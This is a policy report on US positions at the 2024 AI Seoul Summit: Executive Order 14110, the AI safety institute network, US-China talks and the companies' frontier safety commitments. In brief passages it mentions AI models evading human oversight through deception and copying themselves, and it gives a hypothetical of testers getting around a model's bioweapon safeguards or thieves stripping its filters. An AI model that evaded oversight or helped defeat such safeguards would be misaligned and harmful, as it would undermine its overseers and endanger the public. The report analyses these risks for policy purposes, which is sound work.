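# US positions at the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit

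## The summit and the policy the United States brought to it

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed a first summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Much of the discussion concerned frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. At the summit, the United States announced plans for a network of government AI safety institutes and endorsed a leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement on severe AI risks. Sixteen companies, nine of them American, signed voluntary safety commitments. The American positions came from policy that President Joe Biden's administration had developed over the preceding seven months, largely by executive action. President Donald Trump's administration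 has since kept some of these positions and dropped others.

### Format and agenda

The first day consisted of one online session for leaders, co-chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, says it ran from 8:30 to 10:12 in the evening, Japan time, which was early morning in Washington. Nine national governments took part, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, while Australia joined only the resulting documents. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* also lists eleven people from the private sector, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI. If everyone had spoken, each would have had less than five minutes. That is enough for a prepared statement, so officials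 had presumably settled the text of the declaration beforehand.

Ministers met in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald story. China attended this meeting but not the leaders' session. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* programme (2024) divided the day into two sessions. In the first, participants were to present the work of their national safety institutes and discuss an interim scientific report on AI risks, commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The second covered AI's energy demands, its effects on jobs, the mass production of misinformation, and bias.

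That second session reflects a deliberate widening of the agenda beyond safety, which had been Bletchley's focus. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the hosts' three priorities for Seoul as safety, innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair sharing of AI's benefits. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in South Korea, told reporters that participants would discuss the positive side of AI as well as its risks, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI*.

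The United States probably gave up little by accepting the change. Vice President Kamala Harris had argued for a broad view of AI safety six months earlier, in a speech at the US Embassy in London that the White House published. She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action. She then asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and said that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Harris was talking about harms, which is not quite what the Korean organisers meant by innovation and inclusivity. But an American delegation that had taken this position could hardly object to a programme that included labour markets and misinformation.

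The summit had no session dedicated to military AI. Critics whom The Washington Times (2024) interviewed in Seoul objected to this, arguing that the summit did not properly address the weaponisation of AI in the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. The United States was addressing the issue elsewhere. Harris had announced in London that 30 countries had joined an American-led commitment on the responsible use of military AI.

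### Executive Order 14110

The main statement of American policy at the time was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles on subjects including security testing, competition, collective bargaining and privacy. The important part for the Seoul texts is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k).

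The definition has a technical half and a risk half. On the technical side, the model must have been through training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that determine its outputs, and it must be usable in a wide range of contexts. On the risk side, it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

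- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block the dangerous capability, because the test is what the model could do if misused or without those safeguards. Help with weapons and evasion of human oversight both came up again at Seoul as examples of severe risk.

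Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over industry for national defence, to attach reporting duties to the definition. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies that were developing such models, or had shown an intent to do so, to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Because nobody can know a model's capabilities before training it, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them.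 At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days.

Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but it did not allow officials to license a model or delay its release. It also did not require companies to run any particular test before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming. Until then, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted. NIST had 270 days to produce the guidance, which put the deadline in late July 2024, two months after Seoul. American officials therefore went to the summit with a definition of dangerous models and a reporting rule, but without an agreed testing method.

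Section 2(h) of the order also committed the government to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The order rested on presidential authority, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The US AI Safety Institute and its British partner

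The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), housed within NIST, was to do much of the technical work. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department announced it during the Bletchley summit in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could study emerging risks. It was also to coordinate with similar institutes "in ally and partner nations", beginning with Britain's.

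The institute had no power to regulate companies, so it depended on developers' cooperation to examine a model before release. It was created at the president's direction, without a new act of Congress. In London, Harris called the voluntary pledges that leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023 "an initial step" and said the administration wanted legislation.

The US AI Safety Institute was also very new. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. As late as 31 July 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, introduced Kelly at a public event as head of an institution created "in the past few months" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

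The US AI Safety Institute's best-documented foreign agreement before Seoul was with its UK counterpart. Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, collaborate on technical research, carry out at least one joint test, and explore staff exchanges. The two governments also committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries, which made the memorandum a pattern for what Raimondo would propose at Seoul.

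Raimondo presented the deal in strong terms, saying in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, "We aren't running away from these concerns – we're running at them." The commitments are more cautious. Most are statements of what the parties "intend" to do. The promised joint test was to be on a publicly accessible model, so neither side had to provide an unreleased one. The institutes would share information only in accordance with national laws and contracts, so a company that gave one institute access under a confidentiality agreement could presumably keep the results from the other.

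### Talks with China in Geneva

The administration used a separate channel for China. On 14 May 2024, a week before the leaders' session, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to in November 2023. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported beforehand that the meeting would produce no "deliverables".

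Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side in the US-China talks on AI, which also included Commerce officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the Americans had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy systems and for a global consensus on that basis, and had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC".

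*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes different complaints from the two governments. Beijing said it had taken a stern stance on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, and it had previously attacked the Commerce Department's export controls on advanced chips. Watson did not explain what misuse of AI by China she meant. Both governments accepted that AI carries risks, and Washington said it wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition".

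The administration was willing to talk to China about AI risk, but it described the US AISI's testing work as a matter for allies and partners. The institute was part of the same department that restricted China's access to chips, so it is hard to see how the institute could have treated a Chinese counterpart as it did the British one.

### Who spoke for the United States

Harris represented the United States at the leaders' session, as the Washington Times reported, and Asia Business Daily lists her among the participants. BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024), a gallery on the Bulgarian news agency's site, includes an Associated Press photograph of Yoon in Seoul on 21 May, captioned as showing him listening to Harris's speech. It is less certain whether she spoke live, since at least one leader, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan, took part by video message.

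None of the three accounts includes what Harris said, whereas Japan's foreign ministry published a detailed summary of Kishida's message. Her London speech is the closest guide to her views, but it is not evidence of what she told the other leaders in May. Wired reported that a message from Raimondo was also delivered.

The American at the ministers' session on 22 May is even harder to identify. In late April the State Department confirmed that it would send representatives to Seoul but did not name them. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* participants list (2024) includes the United States among 20 governments but names no individuals. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), also records that the United States was present without naming anyone. The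 Associated Press captions in BTA's second *South Korea AI Summit* gallery (2024) identify British, South Korean, German and Saudi officials from that day but no American. The ministerial statement is therefore better evidence of the US position that day than these accounts of the session.

### Doubts about a "mini summit"

Few observers expected much of the event. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), published on 29 April, described a largely virtual "mini summit" with far fewer leaders and ministers attending than at Bletchley. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said governments' approaches differed so radically that it would be difficult for them to go beyond what they had agreed at Bletchley. Others pointed out that debate had moved on from existential risk to copyright, energy and market concentration.

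Some people who had been expected to miss the summit joined the leaders' video call. Canada had said it would stay away, but Prime Minister Justin Trudeau took part. So did Vera Jourova, one of three EU officials whom a spokesperson had ruled out, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which had declined to confirm its attendance. But joining a video call is much easier than flying to Seoul, and the 20 governments that took part were fewer than the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

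After the summit, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson addressed the criticism in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They conceded that attendance was down and press coverage slightly lower. They also saw "some merit" in the complaint that the added topics had diluted what made the first summit distinctive among many diplomatic initiatives on AI. They replied that Bletchley had established the idea of a government AI safety institute and Seoul had given it international scale. By then Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes, the EU had proposed that its AI Office serve the same purpose, and ten countries and the EU had signed a statement of intent to cooperate.

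This defence is reasonable, but it depended heavily on future events. Japan's institute had opened in February, but South Korea's and Canada's were still being planned, and the American one was about six months old. Allen and Adamson expected governments' capacity for AI safety work to "increase dramatically". If it did not, the critics' description of Seoul as a lesser Bletchley would look more accurate.

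## Raimondo's announcement of a network of safety institutes

On 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' session, Raimondo announced that the Commerce Department and the US AI Safety Institute would "help launch a global scientific network for AI safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the intended partners as the safety institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law. The US institute had already announced some form of collaboration with each of them, so the network would build on existing ties.

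The only scheduled step was a meeting later in the year, which the US AI Safety Institute intended to hold with its counterparts and other interested parties in the San Francisco area. The institute had recently set up a presence there and wanted to recruit locally. The Commerce Department also promised "closer collaboration on strategic research and public deliverables" but did not specify either. It announced no budget or membership rules for the network.

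### The strategic vision

Raimondo released a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute the same day. It starts from the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science.

The first principle is a response to the view that safety work holds the industry back. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said at the CSIS event in July that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption drives innovation. Her host, Gregory Allen, compared an unsafe AI system to an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy. The comparison works better for risks that fall on the buyer. A bank will avoid a model that invents figures, but it has much less reason to avoid one that could help a stranger make a weapon. A government institute is most useful for this second kind of risk.

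The second principle helps explain why the administration put the institute inside NIST, which specialises in measurement. The department said that frontier AI lacked standard metrics, that methods of testing and validation were underdeveloped, and that there was too little coordination within and between countries. A law would not have solved the first two problems, because even if Congress had ordered developers to test whether their models would help someone make biological weapons, and to pass, somebody would still have had to design a reliable test.

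The institute's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety; to develop, demonstrate and spread good safety practices; and to support the field's institutions and communities and help them coordinate. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluations and risk mitigation, and do technical research. Kelly admitted that combining these functions in one government body was unusual. She argued that each would improve the others, since researchers still did not know why models produce some of their outputs or which safeguards work best.

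Under the third goal, the institute aimed to "lead" an international network, which was more ambitious than Raimondo's promise to "help launch" one. The network was meant to produce agreed ways of reducing risk and interoperable evaluations, which are tests whose results institutes in different countries can compare and use.

In NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024), an interview broadcast on 22 May, Raimondo said the government would be testing "all of the most sophisticated models" before their public release. This was still a plan at the end of July, when Kelly was looking forward to starting such tests "in the months ahead". She was relying on promises that developers had made to the White House and through the G7 group of large economies. When the interviewer asked whether the institute could stop a company from doing something harmful, Raimondo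 replied that Congress would have to act before there could be fines or criminal penalties.

The institute did not plan to limit its tests to models above the executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kelly told Allen that it would look for substantial increases in capability, because some smaller and more efficient models were outperforming expectations on scientific benchmarks. This was sensible, but it made a shared method of measuring capability more important, because laboratories can disagree about what a model can do more easily than about how many operations were used to train it.

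### How a shared evaluation would work

Suppose two institutes test how well a model can break into computer systems. Both give it the same 100 small programs, each with a hidden flaw, and count how many it exploits. The first institute allows one attempt per program. The second allows ten and counts the program as exploited if any attempt succeeds.

If the model has a 20 percent chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the first institute should expect a score of about 20. At the second, the chance of failing all ten attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the expected score is about 89. Both institutes have tested the model correctly, but a minister who saw the two scores would think they described different models.

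To share the evaluation, the institutes would first agree on the exercises, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the scoring rule. One institute could then run the test and the other could use the result, or both could run it as a check. Their governments could still respond differently to the same result, with one demanding extra safeguards at a score of 15 and the other at 40. Allen made the same point to Kelly with an imaginary safety scale, on which the EU could require a 10 and the United States a 5 as long as they agreed on what the scale measured.

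American, British and Singaporean experts ran the network's first joint test later in 2024 and found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

Developers could also benefit from a common test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for developing the network, based partly on the expectation that companies will not want to give each institute access in a different way or undergo repeated tests that yield the same evidence. Institutes could also specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another studying how useful they would be to someone making a biological weapon.

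Sharing the results is harder than sharing the method. Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) that companies might be less willing to let one institute test a model if they knew that others would see the findings. Some results, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks, also bear on national security. The researchers therefore advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Kelly suggested joint tests of open-source models. These would avoid much of the difficulty because every institute can obtain the models, but they would leave out many of those that Raimondo most wanted to test before release.

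### What the signatories agreed and what Washington added

The ten countries and the EU set out their common position in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), an annex to the Seoul Declaration.

In paragraph 1, the signatories affirmed the importance of international cooperation on AI safety science, based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". They also called safety a key element of responsible innovation, which is close to the first principle of the American strategic vision.

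Paragraph 2 opens with praise for governments that had created or expanded public bodies for AI safety research, testing or guidance. The signatories had in mind "commercially and publicly available AI systems". They did not mention tests before release, and military systems appear to fall outside the description. The numbered parts then go from general aims to possible activities:

- In 2.1, the signatories acknowledged the need for reliable and reproducible evidence to inform policy, and hoped that the world would share equitably in AI's benefits.
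- In 2.2, they intended to use scientific assessments, such as the report commissioned at Bletchley, to guide and align their policies "where appropriate" and in line with their own governance frameworks.
- In 2.3, they intended to take steps towards a common scientific understanding, including by "endeavouring to promote" technical methods that complement each other and work together.
- In 2.4, they listed steps that they "may" take. These include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, creating evaluations and data sets together, and setting up shared technical resources.
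- In 2.5, they intended to coordinate their work so as to set priorities, report progress and promote international standards.

The signatories mentioned the network only in paragraph 3, where they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not name the key partners.

The wording left each government free to decide how much to do. A country could sign the statement, share nothing about any model and create no institute without breaking a promise. The statement qualifies the sharing of model information, the most sensitive item in 2.4, with both "may" and "as appropriate". Some signatories would probably have refused a more demanding text, since several had no institute yet and the European AI Office had legal duties that the others did not.

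The Commerce Department went further than this in several respects, as the table shows.

| Subject | All eleven signatories | The Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A "shared ambition" to develop one | A plan to help launch one, with named partners |
| First step | None specified | A meeting near San Francisco later in 2024 |
| Leadership | None specified | An aim for the US institute to lead |
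| Scope | The science of AI safety | Safety science "and governance" |
| Testing | Joint evaluations "where appropriate" | Tests of the most advanced models, before release according to Raimondo |
| Values | Openness, transparency and reciprocity | Rules from societies that uphold human rights |

The department's list of partners also left out Australia, France, Germany and Italy, which had signed the statement. Commerce credited South Korea, the host, with helping to bring about the agreement, but did not list a South Korean institute among those it was already working with.

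The addition of "governance" could have mattered most. The signatories had kept mainly to science, where scientists can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on policy. By announcing coordination on governance as well, the United States hinted at a larger role for the network, but it did not explain how a group of mostly advisory institutes would fill that role.

### Who launched the network

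The British and American governments both took credit for the network. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, also issued on 21 May, attributed it to the new agreement and to Britain's example at Bletchley. The release said the agreement had "committed nations to work together" on a launch, which is stronger than the agreement's own wording, "shared ambition". Sunak was "delighted we have got agreement today for a network", and Donelan said other nations had followed Britain's "call to arms" by founding institutes. The release does not mention Raimondo's announcement or the planned meeting in California.

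Commerce gave other countries a little more credit that day, describing its plan as building on the understanding that South Korea and "our other partners" had reached through the Seoul statement. It did not single out Britain, the summit's other host. In September, however, the department called Raimondo's May announcement "the launch" of the network in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). Two months later, it issued a fact sheet stating that Commerce and the State Department were launching the network at the San Francisco meeting.

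Outside accounts also differ on who launched the network. Fendorf (2024), in the Council on Foreign Relations' weekly review, wrote that the Commerce Department launched an international consortium on the summit's first day. The Jersey Evening Post's *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* credited the network to ten nations and the EU. Allen and Georgia Adamson, in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), wrote that Raimondo had launched it but called the Seoul statement its "founding document".

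It is probably fairest to credit both the statement and Raimondo's announcement with starting the network, though neither created an organisation in May. The statement gave the project the backing of eleven signatories, and Raimondo offered to hold a first meeting. Without that offer, the signatories could easily have taken their ambition no further. The American invitation would have looked more like an extension of Washington's bilateral deals if there had been no statement.

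The question of credit also affected who could claim to lead the network. Britain had the stronger claim on funding. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, put the UK institute's initial funding at £100 million and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. The Centre, a European think tank, expected Britain to remain the leader. Allen and Adamson, citing their own sources, estimated the British budget at about £50 million a year, or $65 million, more than six times the American figure. They wanted the United States to lead but thought it should commit enough money and staff to deserve the position. The administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work in fiscal year 2025. The American claim rested more on the country's AI companies, which made most of the models the network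 would want to test.

### The case for the design

Kelly's main argument to Allen was that the institutes should not repeat one another's work, because governments and companies were spending far less on AI safety than on AI development. Canada had researchers working on ways to reduce risk, and Singapore was strong in detecting and authenticating AI-generated content. The United States could use their findings and share its own. She wanted the network to be "decentralized, nimble", with technical staff rather than diplomats doing most of the talking.

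A second benefit was lower costs for companies that operate in several countries. Allen and Adamson argued that if ten jurisdictions each required proof of safety by a different metric, compliance would be inefficient and often too expensive. Common definitions would let governments choose different levels of strictness on the same scale, as they do with cars and aircraft. Microsoft, which would benefit from such a system, helped fund their paper. The argument is still sound, and it applies more strongly to small developers than to Microsoft, which can afford a large compliance department.

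The United States also had a specific interest in Europe's AI rules. The EU's AI Act required the European AI Office to have codes of practice ready by 2 May 2025 for developers of the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Almost all of these developers were American. Allen and Adamson pointed out that the office might draw on the network's work if that work was mature enough in time. Membership would therefore give American officials some influence over rules that American companies would have to follow. Even if the Europeans drafted the codes alone, the network would give American officials direct contact with the drafters.

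Raimondo's political case for the network was that the rules of the road for AI should be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The reasoning is that technical standards reflect the values of the people who set them. A test for harmful output, for example, requires someone to decide what counts as harm, and a government that censors its critics could use a safety standard to spread its own definition. This argument is much weaker for a test of whether a model can help make nerve gas, because democracies and autocracies want the same result.

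Kelly offered aviation as a precedent, noting that other countries had adopted many American aircraft safety requirements. She acknowledged that her institute, unlike aviation authorities, issued guidance rather than requirements. The network's "rules" would bind companies only if a government with regulatory power adopted them, and in 2024 the EU was the member closest to doing so.

### Objections over money and duties

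The network's members had no specific obligations to one another. Adan and colleagues described it in November as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". It had no secretariat, no dedicated funding and no formal procedure for deciding who could join. The British and American institutes and other agencies of their governments organised meetings and kept projects going. Allen and Adamson found the same gaps and noted that the Seoul statement contained no goals, leadership structure or voting rules. By default, members could act only by consensus or by choosing to join a project.

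The network's initial members, which the United States listed in September, differed from the signatories of the Seoul statement in May. The list included Kenya, which had not signed, and left out Germany and Italy, which had signed but would take part only through the EU.

Supporters of a stronger structure mostly asked for modest changes. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended a central coordinating body. Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat with permanent British and American posts, some rotating posts, and voluntary contributions at first. These proposals would have made the network less dependent on the goodwill of two governments, but they would also have taken staff time from institutes that CSIS estimated typically had 20 to 30 employees. An informal start was reasonable for institutes that small. The risk was that a new government in Washington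 or London could withdraw its support without leaving a treaty or canceling a contribution.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned whether voluntary testing could work when a safety institute needed a company's permission to see a model. In a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), it added that companies' commercial incentives also shaped the tests, favouring performance and reputational risks over harms that might matter more to society. The criticism was aimed mainly at Britain's institute, but the American one had the same weakness. Cooperation between the eleven signatories could improve the quality of tests without obliging developers to take them.

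### Whether anyone invited China

China did not sign the Seoul statement and was not part of the network. Neither the American nor the British government explained why in its announcement. China took part in the wider summit, and six months earlier it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The Seoul text uses the narrower phrase "key partners".

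NPR's Ari Shapiro asked Raimondo how effective the arrangements could be without China, which exports AI technology to many countries. She replied that the United States ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to participate but was "beginning with our like-minded countries". She said there was "work to do with China" and that the two governments might agree on standards to keep AI out of nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. Shapiro did not directly ask whether China had been invited to join the network, and Raimondo did not say. In September, she told the Associated Press that officials were still working out which other scientists might come to San Francisco, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

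DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reported three explanations for China's absence that were then circulating in private. Bureaucratic friction might have kept China from setting up an institute. The organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The analysts concluded that "the back story remains unclear", though they thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

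China's lack of an institute cannot fully explain its absence from the network, because Australia signed the statement and became an initial member before saying whether it would create one. Raimondo's remark about like-minded countries suggests that political alignment mattered more, which would fit the administration's decision to keep its talks with China separate. Someone may still have approached Beijing privately and been turned down.

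Leaving China out had a clear drawback, because China was developing advanced models and an accident or terrorist attack involving one of them would also affect other countries. The case for exclusion depends on what members share. Adan and colleagues noted that the techniques testers need to draw out a model's full capabilities could also help a rival build stronger systems. Sharing definitions of safety incidents and general testing standards is far less risky. The researchers therefore suggested making China an associate member without a vote, or admitting particular Chinese universities and laboratories as observers on selected projects.

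China presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. According to DigiChina, it was a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with no announced director and no clear status as a government office. Its stated purpose was to represent China in dialogue with AI security research institutions abroad. The network's members now had a Chinese body they could invite, but its creation did not settle whether the United States wanted them to invite it.

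## The company safety commitments and Washington's stance on them

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI companies had signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating how much risk from its models it would tolerate and what it would do as a model approached that limit. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more companies, including the American firms Nvidia and Magic, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

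### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. The signatories promised three outcomes: they would manage the risks of frontier AI effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

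- **I.** Companies assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and the results of outside tests.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. They also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
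- **III.** They explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all this, and both contribute to and take account of best practice and international standards.
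- **VI.** They assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises in I to V.
- **VII.** They report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They share details that they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments.
- **VIII.** They explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

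The only deadline was for each company to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The companies did not define severe risk. They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model, provided it was possible to assess whether the model had crossed it. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, so long as they told the public and gave reasons.

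### A model near a biological-weapons threshold

Suppose an American company thinks its next model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Under paragraph II of the commitments, it needs a limit that it can test. It asks 100 untrained volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, and experts grade the plans. With only a search engine, 10 volunteers produce a workable plan. The company decides that 30 or more workable plans with the model's help would be intolerable, and it publishes this threshold with its reasons.

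Halfway through the model's training, volunteers using it score 22. The company should note this score because it has promised to monitor how close it is to the threshold. When training ends, the score is 45. The threshold applies to the risk that remains after mitigation, so this score does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

Under paragraph III, the company now trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations. It also tightens security around the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing. It then repeats the test with the safeguards on and lets the volunteers try to get around them. If the score falls to 15, the company can release the model under paragraph IV.

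If the volunteers defeat the safeguards easily and the score falls only to 38, the company can delay the release and improve the safeguards, or offer the model only to customers it has vetted. If nothing brings the risk below the threshold, it has promised not to deploy the model. It may also have to stop development, for example if its security is too weak to prevent theft, because a stolen model would be dangerous even if the company never released it.

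The Associated Press, in a story carried by the Manila Bulletin, wrote that companies would have to "hit the kill switch" in such cases, which suggests an emergency shutdown. Paragraph IV is mostly about deciding whether to continue with a model, and the companies did not specify how they would withdraw one that millions of people were already using.

The company makes every judgement in this example. It picks the test and the number 30, and it decides when it has tried enough mitigations and how to treat uncertainty. If the true success rate with the safeguards on were 35 percent, a test with 100 volunteers would still give a score below 30 about one time in eight. A cautious company would repeat the test or leave a margin, but the commitments do not require either.

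### How much was already American policy

Besides the eight paragraphs, the companies affirmed that they would implement "current best practices" and listed eight. All eight come from the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023, in the same order and often in the same words. The table compares them with the list in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

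| Practice | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for misuse, societal risks and national security | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | Among companies and governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | A promise to work towards it, without partners or subjects |
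| Security | Protection of unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | The same |
| Finding flaws | Incentives for outsiders to find and report them | The same |
| AI-generated audio and images | Ways for users to recognise them, including watermarks, data on origin or both | Ways for users to recognise them |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, with a discussion of societal risks | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
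| Research on societal risks | A priority, including bias, discrimination and privacy | A priority, without examples |
| Public benefit | Frontier AI for "society's greatest challenges" | Frontier AI for "the world's greatest challenges" |

The White House list is more specific. Under red-teaming, for instance, companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's control of physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and bias. At Seoul, the companies kept societal risks as a research subject but dropped them from red-teaming and public reporting. This is a little surprising, since the hosts had widened the summit's agenda beyond safety.

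The Seoul pledges are broader than the White House commitments in one respect, because they cover models that match the most advanced ones as well as models that exceed them. Where the White House commitments concern particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Most of the American signatories had already made these commitments. Seven of them did so in July 2023, and IBM followed in September, together with Canada's Cohere, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). xAI was the only American signatory that had not. The summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea, knew the American commitments well because they were among the 20 governments the White House had consulted about them, according to the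 White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

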